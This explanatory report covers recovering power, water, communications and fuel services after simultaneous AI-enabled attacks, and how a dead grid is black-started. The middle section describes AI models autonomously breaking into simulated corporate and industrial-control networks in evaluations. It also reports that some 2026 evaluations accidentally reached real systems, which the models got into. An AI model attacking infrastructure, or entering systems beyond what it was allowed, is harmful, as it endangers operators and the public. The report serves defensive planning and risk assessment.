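# Recovering power, communications and other critical infrastructure after simultaneous AI-enabled attacks

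## What makes recovery harder when several sectors fail at once?

Critical infrastructure means the services a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, telephone and internet service, drinking water, fuel, payments and transport. Since 2001, US law has applied the term to systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The US government sorts them into sixteen sectors, and other countries use different lists that overlap heavily.

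Power, communications, water and fuel services each fail occasionally, and their operators are practised at restoring them. Recovery is harder when several fail at once, because these services depend on one another to run, and often to restart.

Restoration means getting service back to users, perhaps in reduced form, such as electricity for a few hours a day. Recovery is the whole return to dependable operation, including repair, rebuilding and, after an attack, removing the attacker. A country could restore most of its power in days and still be recovering months later.

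### Who runs these services, and with what

Recovery across several sectors depends on many separate organisations telling one another what is broken, and on their having an agreed way to do it. In the United States, private companies own much of the critical infrastructure, including more than 80 percent in energy, according to *Energy Sector*, a page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Electricity alone involves thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives. CISA, the federal agency that coordinates protection across the sectors, works with such companies mostly through voluntary partnerships. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework under which companies and agencies had discussed infrastructure problems in confidence, and moved to hand more of the work to the states. As of early 2026, a replacement for the framework was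 reportedly still under consideration, according to the Congressional Research Service.

There is also no dependable list of which assets matter most. The federal database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. Later reforms tightened the criteria, and GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has described a further shift in focus from whole sectors to the particular systems whose disruption would do the most harm. That is probably the right direction for recovery too, because crews restart individual facilities, such as pumping stations, rather than whole sectors.

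Most of these services now run on two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles work such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, opening valves and switching circuits. Much of it is connected through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets operators in a control room monitor and control distant equipment. A SCADA system has a server at the control centre and small controllers at the field sites, linked by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite.

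Operational technology (OT) differs from office IT in ways that slow the replacement of compromised systems, even when everybody agrees on what to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes these differences. Someone can reboot an office computer when it misbehaves, but an operator often cannot reboot a controller in the middle of a physical process and has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. IT equipment lasts three to five years, whereas OT commonly stays in service for ten to fifteen, sometimes on operating systems that are no longer supported. Engineers must test OT software changes thoroughly before installing them, because the first concern is human safety rather than data, as it usually is in IT. Support may come from a single vendor, and the equipment may be at a remote site that is hard to reach.

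One advantage of OT is that some of it can run in what NIST calls manual mode, with people in complete control of the process. How much this helps depends on how many people are available to run it.

### Four ways in which services are tied together

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) distinguished four classes of interdependency in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, and their terms are the usual vocabulary. The examples below are also theirs, taken from extracts that Penn State World Campus reproduces for its students.

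A physical interdependency exists when two infrastructures each need something material that the other produces. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity. A cyber interdependency exists when an infrastructure needs incoming information to work, as a power grid does when its operators control it through SCADA. A geographic interdependency exists when infrastructures are close enough for one local event to affect them all. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, as well as the road. Logical interdependency covers all other links, which usually involve human decisions. For example, low petrol prices can lead more people to drive on holiday, which congests the roads.

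Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, define an interdependency as a two-way relation made up of two dependencies. Power and communications fit that definition well, since phone networks run on electricity and grid operators need communications to see and control the grid. The label is a little loose for a cable and a power line under the same bridge, which share a hazard but don't need each other. Geographic closeness affects which systems fail together, while physical and cyber links determine which systems have to wait for others during recovery.

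Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, also distinguish direct from indirect dependence. A household depends directly on its water utility and indirectly on the electricity that drives the utility's pumps. A household with its own generator may not notice this indirect dependence until its water stops.

### Three ways to lose several sectors

The first is a cascade, in which one failure brings down others that rely on it. In NIST's example, a fault interrupts the microwave link that a transmission company uses for its SCADA system. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. This creates a severe imbalance between supply and demand on the grid, which leads to a widespread blackout. Oil and gas production, refineries, pipelines, water treatment and sewage collection may then stop for lack of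 electricity. Power engineers also use "cascade" more narrowly, for lines and generators that trip one after another within the grid (Fraunhofer, *Cascading Failure*). The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a cascade in the broad sense because it also disrupted transport and communications (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience*).

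Several sectors can also fail from a common cause. The standard example is a hurricane that blocks roads and brings down power and telephone lines in the same few hours. *Common Cause Failure*, a reference entry from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, limits the term to one area and one time frame. That definition fits storms and collapsed bridges better than software, because a faulty update to a program that banks, airlines and water companies all run would be a common cause that is not confined to one area.

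The third way several sectors can fail at once is through separate, coordinated attacks. In this report, a simultaneous attack is a coordinated attack that disables services in two or more sectors before the first has recovered. An attack on fuel distribution five days after an attack on the grid would count if the grid were still recovering. The delay might increase the damage, because backup generators would already have burned most of their fuel.

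In July 2026, hackers struck water systems in several US states at once, according to US officials cited in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Some utilities took their systems offline, switched to manual operation and told customers to boil their water. The attack hit many places but only one sector, so it was not simultaneous in the sense above, and the utilities could presumably still telephone for help and buy diesel. The next month, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI was speeding up attacks on everyday utilities generally.

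Control room operators may be unable for some time to tell these routes apart, or to tell them from coincidence. In November 2026 the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, trouble at banks and a failure of internal systems at the National Security Agency, all within about a week. According to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, officials found no evidence that anyone had coordinated the failures, and they traced the halt to flights to problems during an upgrade of old equipment. A utility manager in such a week has to decide early whether a local fault is an isolated problem or part of something larger, because the two call for different actions.

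### The missing neighbour

Recovery normally depends on other services that still work. After a cascade that began in the grid, the water pumps and telephone exchanges are mostly undamaged and only need electricity, so the repair effort can concentrate on the grid. Line crews find their way by mobile phone while the masts still have battery power, they fill their trucks at stations that still have fuel and generators, and the utility pays for parts through a bank that is open. After a hurricane the damage is wider and often worse, but it is limited to one region, and crews and equipment come in from outside.

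When attacks hit several sectors separately, each sector has its own damage to repair, so restoring electricity does not restart a water plant whose controllers no longer work. The phone company cannot help the power company because it is also recovering from an attack. Distance offers less protection too, since an attacker who works over networks is not confined to one region. A utility three states away may be undamaged but still keep its specialists at home for fear of being attacked next.

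Some made-up numbers show how much turns on this. Suppose the grid takes two days to repair and the phone network three.

| What has happened | Time until both work |
|---|---|
| Only the grid is broken; the phones return with the power | 2 days |
| Both are broken, and separate crews repair them side by side | 3 days |
| Both are broken, and the grid crews cannot start until the phones work | 5 days |
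| Both are broken, and one specialist team has to do both jobs | 5 days |
| Both are broken, and each repair needs the other service first | No end without outside help |

The damage is identical in the last four rows, and only the waiting time differs. Real cases would be less clear-cut, since crews find workarounds and some utilities have their own radio systems. A simultaneous cyberattack could also be easier to recover from than a hurricane in one respect, because it may leave poles, pipes and transformers intact. Recovering four sectors does not necessarily take four times as long as recovering one, and it may not take longer than recovering one sector with heavy physical damage.

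The last row of the table shows a bootstrap dependency, in which two systems each need the other in order to restart. Grid operators have long planned for one version of this problem through black start, which means restarting a power grid without outside electricity. Circular dependencies that pass through two or three industries are harder to notice in advance, because a planner who sees only one sector sees only part of the circle. Lewis and Petit observe that governments and companies tend to manage and regulate each sector in isolation.

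Competition for the same people and supplies may well limit recovery before more exotic problems do. In 2024, CISA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that their threat-hunting and incident-response service had four federal employees and five contractors for operational technology (OT), too few to respond to significant attacks in several places at once (GAO, *Cybersecurity*, 2024). CISA has since hired more OT experts, though GAO still lists its recommendation on workforce planning as open. Vendors and utilities also employ their own engineers, but where a single vendor supports a type of controller, every customer with that controller will be calling the same firm.

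Operators may also depend on the same supplies. Endurance is how long a facility can run on its own batteries, fuel, supplies and staff, and each operator tends to estimate its own by assuming that deliveries will resume. If hospitals, telephone exchanges and water plants all count on the same fuel distributor, their estimates cannot all be right. Lewis and Petit argue that generators, stored fuel and a place in the refuelling queue are not enough, and that regions need to agree on restoration priorities and on how to move resources around. In the 2001 terminology, this is a logical interdependency, because the hospital and the telephone exchange are connected by somebody's decision about where to send a fuel truck, not by a pipe or cable.

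Recovery is also harder when operators don't know which systems they can trust. A controller that an intruder has altered may look normal and fail again a week later, unlike a fallen power line, which is visibly down and stays up once a crew has repaired it. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, lists the circumstances in which operators may have to reinstall control systems completely: the intruder acted before the operator cut the connections, the operator has little confidence that the intruder is gone, or the everyday backups may be tainted. Operators may also shut down equipment that nobody has tampered with because they can't be sure it is safe. In 2021 criminals broke into the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down its operational technology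 as a precaution, which halted 8,850 kilometres of pipeline, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

After a simultaneous attack, operators in every affected sector would face that choice at the same time, each unsure about its own systems and the data arriving from its neighbours. The cautious option is to isolate vital systems, disconnecting them from all other networks while continuing to provide the service. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to do this for three months, and CISA advises planning for weeks to months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Isolation adds work, because staff must handle manually whatever used to pass automatically between the isolated systems and the rest of the company, and those staff may be the same engineers needed for repairs.

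## How realistic are AI-enabled attacks on several sectors at once?

By December 2026, AI models could break into a hardened simulated company network without human help, and hackers were using AI-written code against equipment that water utilities rely on. But the attacks that became known that year did limited harm. The likelihood of a simultaneous attack depends mostly on how much harder it is to keep services down in several sectors than to break into many networks, and experts disagree about that.

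### What AI models have done in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed the design, and the builders did not deliberately plant a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The five hours in the title refers to its fastest run.

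In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to completely solve a much easier cyber range. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model then became the first to solve a simulated industrial control system.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
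| Small company, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Hardened company (Zero Energy) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Hardened company (Zero Energy) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Hardened company (Zero Energy) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Several conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network had automated protection but no security team watching and responding. It was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). However, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".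 The models had no internet access, and better tools or a human guide might have improved their results.

The Zero Energy test simulates office IT, despite its name, so it involved no physical equipment. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it also can't establish whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. An attack on several sectors at once would probably need all of those abilities.

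The institute's results support the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

Progress has been fast by other measures too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year, while the institute's estimate three months earlier implied less than a threefold increase. The evaluation company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and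 hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top class. The labels are a rough guide, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to piece together the steps of an attack, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans, and three of the models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded 17.9 to 31.9 percent of the time, less often than the best foreign open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), at 36.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models,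 which makes this spread hard to interpret. The models also carried out none of the plans, so a 90 percent success rate at planning is weak evidence of how likely an actual outage is.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that some security evaluations accidentally reached real systems in the summer of 2026, and that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into them, mostly by basic means. These accidents are evidence that the models' skills carry over to real networks, at least poorly secured ones.

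### What attackers did in 2026

The July 2026 attacks on US water systems were broad but shallow. Minnesota's IT agency said a "coordinated cyberattack" had targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted operational technology (OT). By 3 August, the count of affected states had reached seven and the FBI had issued an alert (Shea, 2026, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*).

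Minnesota officials initially knew of no city that had asked residents to change their water use. A month later, Sabin reported that the disruption had been limited overall but that hackers had affected water pressure in some towns, which explains the precautionary boil-water notices.

On 30 July, within days of the attacks, authorities were still looking for the source and officials were warning about Iranian hackers, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). Vicens noted that the attacks resembled earlier ones that officials had attributed to hackers affiliated with Iran. This resemblance is fairly weak evidence of who was responsible, because one group can copy another.

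The clearest sign that AI played a part came in August, when US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of equipment common in critical infrastructure. Sabin reported that this equipment had played a key role in the water attacks, though the script was not necessarily in use in July. It is fairly clear that attackers used AI, but much less clear that they needed it, because a skilled hacker could have written such a script without it.

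The third event is the least certain. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a British power plant at around the time the water attacks began, and that the plant shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider power supply. As of late August, the type of plant, the devices involved and whether AI played any role were still unknown. It is also unclear whether the hackers shut down the plant or its operators did so as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline's operators did in 2021.

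Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a security firm, told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same group carried out the American and British attacks. If he is right, one group disrupted facilities in two sectors and two countries within weeks. That would still fall short of a simultaneous attack, since the British shutdown apparently did not interrupt the public's electricity.

British officials' view of the wider trend changed during the autumn. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes that vendors were issuing. Experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).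 It added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. The early November assessment and the NCSC's announcement can both be true if attackers were switching to AI faster than the total number of attacks was growing. The evidence may also have taken time to arrive.

### Why AI could make simultaneity cheaper

An attacker who wants to disable power, water and telephones together has traditionally needed expertise in all of them. Mueller said that hackers might once have had to obtain specialised devices or study their manuals before they could attack them successfully. The security specialists Sabin interviewed said that AI reduces the time, cost and expertise this takes. The August warning is some evidence for this, although it is unclear from the warning how skilled the hackers involved already were.

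AI also lets an attacker work on many targets in parallel. The international security expert Emerson Brooking told Skinner that more actors than ever can now find and exploit weaknesses, "potentially against hundreds of targets at once." At the median price in the Zero Energy results, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000 in computing, and an attacker could run them at the same time. Real networks might be easier or harder to attack than the test network, but computing costs seem unlikely to be the main obstacle.

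Making many attempts in parallel raises an attacker's chance of disrupting several sectors at once. Suppose each attempt to disrupt a utility has a 30 percent chance of working. An attacker who tries one utility in each of four sectors has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding in all four (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). With ten attempts per sector, the chance of at least one success in every sector is (1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁴, or about 89 percent.

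The calculation uses invented numbers and unrealistically assumes that the attempts are independent. The first detected intrusion will put other operators on guard, making later attempts less likely to succeed, but a flaw in widely used software could expose many operators at once. More importantly, a "success" might mean hitting only one small utility in each sector, and a country could recover from that without much trouble. Minnesota's experience fits this pattern, since many systems were hit but each lost little.

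Safeguards on commercial models may not keep these abilities scarce for long. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks in the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps in capability of spring 2026. The NCSC says attackers already combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models".

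### Why lasting physical effects remain harder

After breaking in, an attacker planning a simultaneous attack has to stay undetected in every target until the chosen moment. This gets harder as the number of targets grows, because a single discovery can alert the other operators. The attacker also has to cause an outage that the operator cannot quickly reverse by hand.

The tests provide little evidence that AI can attack several sectors at once. The industrial range comes closest. One model succeeded there in three of ten attempts, but it faced no active defenders, and the AI Security Institute says its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts at the time.

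In real attacks, hackers reached dozens of water systems, and the worst reported effects were on water pressure in some towns. Human hackers had attacked power systems before, including in Ukraine and Poland. Physical disruption therefore does not require AI, but it has been difficult to sustain. The law professor William Banks told Skinner that the US grid has many redundant defences, though a successful breach could still leave customers without power for "days or weeks."

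One weakness of this evidence is that it goes out of date quickly, as no model had finished even the institute's easy range before April. Another is that attackers may have chosen to do little harm. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has said that hostile states are behind most cyberattacks on British infrastructure, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* puts the share at 75%. A state may prefer to send a warning, or to save its access for a war. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, so a simultaneous attack may depend more on a political crisis than on improvements in AI models.

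Attackers can also cause disruption without much skill. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. Brooking expects responders to take additional systems offline as a precaution if recovery goes badly. A clumsy attack on many operators could therefore stop more services than the attacker stopped directly. Those outages would probably be shorter than ones involving damaged equipment.

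There is also disagreement, even within the NCSC, about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The agency's annual report says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor and change them. The British government is already using AI to look for flaws in its own networks, and one trial found hundreds of potential problems. But Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His argument seems stronger for OT, at least for now, because defenders gain less from owning a controller when they have to wait for a planned outage to replace its software.

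Short disruptions in several sectors at once look realistic with the abilities attackers already have. Long, coordinated outages look much less likely, though the evidence for that is limited to a few tests and one year of events. Official forecasts don't show how likely such outages are. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, but one such attack could affect only a single company.

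### Attack or coincidence?

The technology outages of November 2026 suggest how confusing the first days of a simultaneous attack could be. Officials found no sign of coordination, but the cluster included a security incident involving customer data at the bank JPMorgan Chase, alongside failures with ordinary causes. According to Skinner, Hakeem Jeffries, a Democratic leader in Congress, asked for briefings because it was unclear whether "some malignant activity" was involved, and two Republican senators also wanted more information. The activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries without evidence and urged Americans to keep cash on hand.

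Finding a separate cause for each failure is stronger evidence against a coordinated attack than finding no sign of coordination. Investigators often can't identify all the causes until engineers have examined every system, and a 2022 report from a CISA programme, which Skinner cites, lists lost forensic evidence among the problems of the first 48 hours. AI may make clusters of failures more common even without an attack. Brooking points out that every attempt to fix a vulnerability risks knocking dependent systems offline, and AI is increasing the number of vulnerabilities that need fixing.

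People can also mistake an attack for a coincidence. In Minnesota, local media first reported notices from four cities. A day later the state disclosed that the attack had targeted more than 30 systems, and within another week the number of affected states had reached seven. The victims were similar organisations in one sector, and they reported similar trouble. If they had been a water utility, a phone company and a bank, each would have reported to different authorities, and the connection would probably have taken longer to find.

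## How is a dead power grid restarted?

Most power stations need electricity to start. A large steam plant must run pumps and fans before its turbine can generate power, and their motors normally draw electricity from the grid. After a complete blackout the grid cannot supply it, so operators use the small number of stations that can start by themselves to start the rest.

A black start is slow even when nothing is damaged. The first generator is usually small, and the equipment it has to energise can easily trip it, forcing the operators to start again.

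### Borrowing power from a neighbour

Operators avoid a black start if they can. According to the US National Academies' report *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a working part of the grid almost always borders the dead one, and the most effective approach is then to restore power from the edges inwards. The working part supplies starting power, and its generators already hold frequency and voltage steady. They are so large compared with the first few districts that reconnecting each one barely disturbs them.

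In what European rules call top-down re-energisation, the operator of the dead grid asks neighbouring operators for power. They have to help unless doing so would push their own systems into an emergency or a blackout. If they can't help, the dead grid's operator must work bottom-up, from self-starting stations inside its own area. British planners use "bottom-up" to mean starting with small generators on local networks, and "top-down" to mean starting with large stations on the high-voltage network.

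The exception in the European rules is more likely to apply after a simultaneous attack. A neighbour whose control systems are also under attack may have no power to spare, or may disconnect the lines between the two grids to protect itself.

### The steps of a black start

Operators first find out which parts of the grid have lost power and which are damaged. The *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), assumes that 2.5 hours will pass between confirming a blackout and supplying the first block of customers. In that time staff have to establish the state of the network, choose a strategy, send instructions and prepare the lines.

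Operators prepare partly by opening circuit breakers across the dead area. If the breakers stayed closed, the first generator would have to supply every motor and appliance in the region at once and would trip immediately. Opening them also divides the network into pieces that operators can reconnect one at a time.

The black-start unit then starts, typically with the help of a battery or a small diesel engine, and energises a busbar, the set of conductors that joins the lines at a station. From there, operators extend the supply along a cranking path, the lines and substations that carry power from the black-start unit to the next power station. The hardest step there is often starting the largest motor, because a motor draws several times its normal current as it begins to turn. Once the station's motors are running, it can start generating and connect to the black-start unit.

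The two stations now form an island, a part of the grid balanced only by its own generators. Large generators cannot run steadily at very low output, so operators soon need to connect customers who will use the power. They do this in blocks, such as one district at a time. Local network companies in Britain plan these blocks beforehand, and NESO's model assumes that they can add one every ten minutes on average.

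Other islands may be growing elsewhere. To join two of them, operators adjust one until its voltage and frequency match the other's and the two waves are in step, and then close the breaker between them. Closing the breaker while the islands are out of step sends a surge through both and can damage generators. Operators join islands because a larger one is more stable when a new block is connected or a generator is lost.

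The last step is a return to normal control. Within an island, the local transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage network, also manages the frequency. Normally a balancing authority does this for a much larger area, with software that automatically adjusts many generators. In 2016, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed the restoration plans of nine US utilities and grid operators. They found the plans mostly thorough but recommended more practice in handing back control and a study of how operators would manage without SCADA. PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, covers the handover in its operator course *System Restoration* (2025).

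### The physics that sets the pace

An island stores very little energy, so its generators have to match the load from second to second. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When operators connect a block of customers, the extra load slows the generators, and the frequency falls until the governors, which control the generators' speed, let in more water, steam or gas.

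How far it falls depends on the governors' droop, which is the drop in frequency between no load and full load. A 60 Hz generator with 5 percent droop would run 3 Hz slower at full load than at no load if nobody adjusted it. For a small block of load, the fall is proportional to the block's share of the capacity online:

fall in frequency = droop × (block ÷ online capacity) × normal frequency

Picking up a block of load equal to 5 percent of online capacity therefore lowers the frequency of a 60 Hz island by 0.05 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.15 Hz until it is corrected. The frequency dips further for the first few seconds because governors take time to respond.

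The next table applies the formula to islands of different sizes, all with 5 percent droop.

| Online capacity | Fall caused by a 10 MW block | Block that causes a fall of 0.15 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.30 Hz | 5 MW |
| 200 MW | 0.15 Hz | 10 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 0.03 Hz | 50 MW |
| 10,000 MW | 0.003 Hz | 500 MW |

Operators have to bring the frequency back up before connecting the next block of load, or the drops would add up. Usually one generator does this automatically. Its governor is set to zero droop, so the generator holds the same speed at any load within its capacity. A second generator on this setting could work against the first, so the others keep their droop and share the load.

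A black start speeds up as it goes on because operators can reconnect load in bigger blocks only when more power stations join. If each block is 5 percent of an island's generating capacity and operators wait ten minutes between blocks, loading the generators fully takes 20 blocks, or more than three hours. A grid that restores 2 percent of its customers in the first six hours may still be on schedule.

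NESO's model for Britain allows twelve local restoration plans to run at the same time. If each added a block of demand every ten minutes from hour 2.5 to hour 24, that would be about 1,550 blocks. To supply 60 percent of an assumed national demand of 40,000 MW, the blocks would have to average about 15 MW, or 31 MW if each took 20 minutes. This calculation is only a rough guide because real islands merge and grow. NESO estimates that adding blocks every ten minutes in every region would reach the 60 percent mark about a third faster than Britain's existing capability.

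Voltage can also rise too high. A long power line behaves like a capacitor, storing and releasing a little energy in every cycle, which pushes the voltage up. Current flowing to customers normally counteracts this, but when an energised line has almost no load, the voltage at its far end can exceed what the equipment tolerates. The black-start unit has to absorb the surplus, which engineers call reactive power, and a small unit can absorb only a limited amount. Operators therefore energise no more line than they need, switch in devices that absorb reactive power, or connect some customers to lower the voltage.

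Switching on a transformer can trip a small generator. When a transformer goes out of service, its iron core stays partly magnetised, sometimes at 50 to 90 percent of the highest level in normal operation, according to a second review by FERC staff, from 2018. Reapplying the voltage adds to this remaining magnetism, and the transformer may briefly draw several times its full-load current. One participant in the review found in a test that its 13.8 kilovolt (kV) black-start unit could not energise a large transformer on the cranking path. It solved the problem by turning the generator down to about 4 kV, energising the whole path at that level, waiting a few minutes and then raising everything to normal voltage together.

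Customer demand is harder to predict than the behavior of transformers. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, so only some run at any moment. After several hours without power, nearly all of them switch on when it returns, and their motors draw extra current as they start. Engineers call this cold load pickup. If planners expect a block of customers to draw 5 percent of capacity and it draws twice that, the frequency falls by 0.30 Hz instead of 0.15 Hz.

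Planners can also overestimate demand. NESO, which describes the subject as under-researched, notes that much of the expected demand may never appear after a national blackout. A factory may stay shut for the day, for example. Solar panels can also reconnect by themselves some minutes after the power returns and supply some of a block's demand, so a block that was the right size at first may shrink.

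NESO's model includes a 5 percent chance that an island will reject a new block. If that chance stayed the same each time, an island would have only a 36 percent chance of accepting 20 blocks in a row (0.95²⁰). With a 1 percent chance of rejection, it would have an 82 percent chance. In the model, the odds are better than 36 percent because NESO assumes that rejection becomes less likely as a generator takes on load. Even so, NESO estimates that reducing rejections to 1 percent would cut the time needed to restore 60 percent of demand by 24 percent compared with existing capability. Better forecasts of each district's demand could therefore save nearly as much time as faster switching, without requiring new power stations.

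### Why most customers have to wait

Nuclear stations get power first in a black start because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its cooling pumps need power. The stations have emergency generators, but operators don't want to depend on them for longer than necessary. The National Academies describe supplying power for safe shutdown as the first task of the black-start units, ahead of starting other stations. One grid operator in FERC's 2018 review used planning software with a target, usually four hours, for getting outside power to nuclear stations.

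This safety measure slows the rest of the restart because a reactor that is cooling down draws power from the island without supplying any. Geography can lengthen the delay. One participant had too few black-start units, and its priority loads, including nuclear stations, were in awkward places. Its plan therefore sent power past major population centres at first, which delayed both their restoration and the building of stronger islands.

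Other power stations get power next because they can supply more than they need to start. If an island has 10 MW to spare, a large power station could use it to start its pumps and fans and might supply 200 MW some hours later, while homes would only consume it. For a similar reason, some plans give early power to the electric compressors that push gas through pipelines to gas-fired stations. The participants' priority lists also included oil pipeline pumps, military sites, flood control, hospitals and emergency operations centres.

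Some ordinary customers still get power very early because their district is the right size and in the right place to provide the load a generator needs or to lower the voltage on a line. A hospital on a weak branch of the network may wait longer than a shopping street beside the black-start unit, which will be hard to explain to the public.

The US *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires a restoration plan to continue until operators no longer have to choose the next load to reconnect based on the need to control frequency or voltage. Operators can fully follow social priorities only after that point.

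### Which power stations can start on their own

Hydroelectric stations are the traditional choice for restarting a grid. The water behind the dam already stores the energy, and opening the gates takes little power. But dams are often far from cities and large power stations, and the long lines between them raise the voltage. FERC's 2018 review cites a project that used small, remote hydro units to start a large coal-fired station in simulations and field tests. The engineers concluded that this method was realistic after minor changes to equipment and procedures.

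Gas turbines are easier to place where the grid needs them, and some start within minutes, but they need fuel. Most participants had units that could burn either gas or oil, and some kept enough fuel on site for 48 to 72 hours. One participant relied mostly on units that burned only gas and had no fuel storage. The review recommended that owners of such units add a second fuel or get firmer supply contracts, though a contract helps little if the pipeline has stopped.

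The participants also used coal and gas-fired steam plants, and their black-start resources ranged from single units of about 50 megavolt-amperes (roughly 50 MW) to groups of more than 1,000 megavolt-amperes. Some power stations don't need to be restarted because they keep running when the grid fails. They disconnect automatically, run at low output to supply their own equipment, and reconnect when operators are ready for them.

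Batteries respond almost instantly and need no fuel deliveries, but they run down. The Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in California, put a $38 million battery into service in 2016, partly to black-start a nearby gas-fired station. It can deliver 33 megawatts and stores 20 megawatt-hours, so at full power it lasts about 36 minutes. That may be plenty to start a gas turbine, but not to supply a town while operators make four or five restart attempts. A battery also helps only if it holds enough charge when the blackout begins, and an owner who trades electricity for profit will sometimes have emptied it.

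Batteries and solar panels need an inverter to convert their direct current into alternating current. Most inverters follow the voltage wave already on the grid, so they can't work on a dead one. A grid-forming inverter produces the wave itself and can raise the voltage gradually from zero, which reduces the surge into transformers. But inverters tolerate much less excess current than a spinning generator of the same rating, so a motor or transformer switched on at full voltage can overload them.

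Official plans so far make little use of these newer sources. None of the participants in the 2018 review used wind or solar power for black start, although some were discussing batteries with suppliers. NESO has an innovation project on using batteries connected to local networks. Its draft framework leaves larger battery plants that could anchor a power island until 2029 or later.

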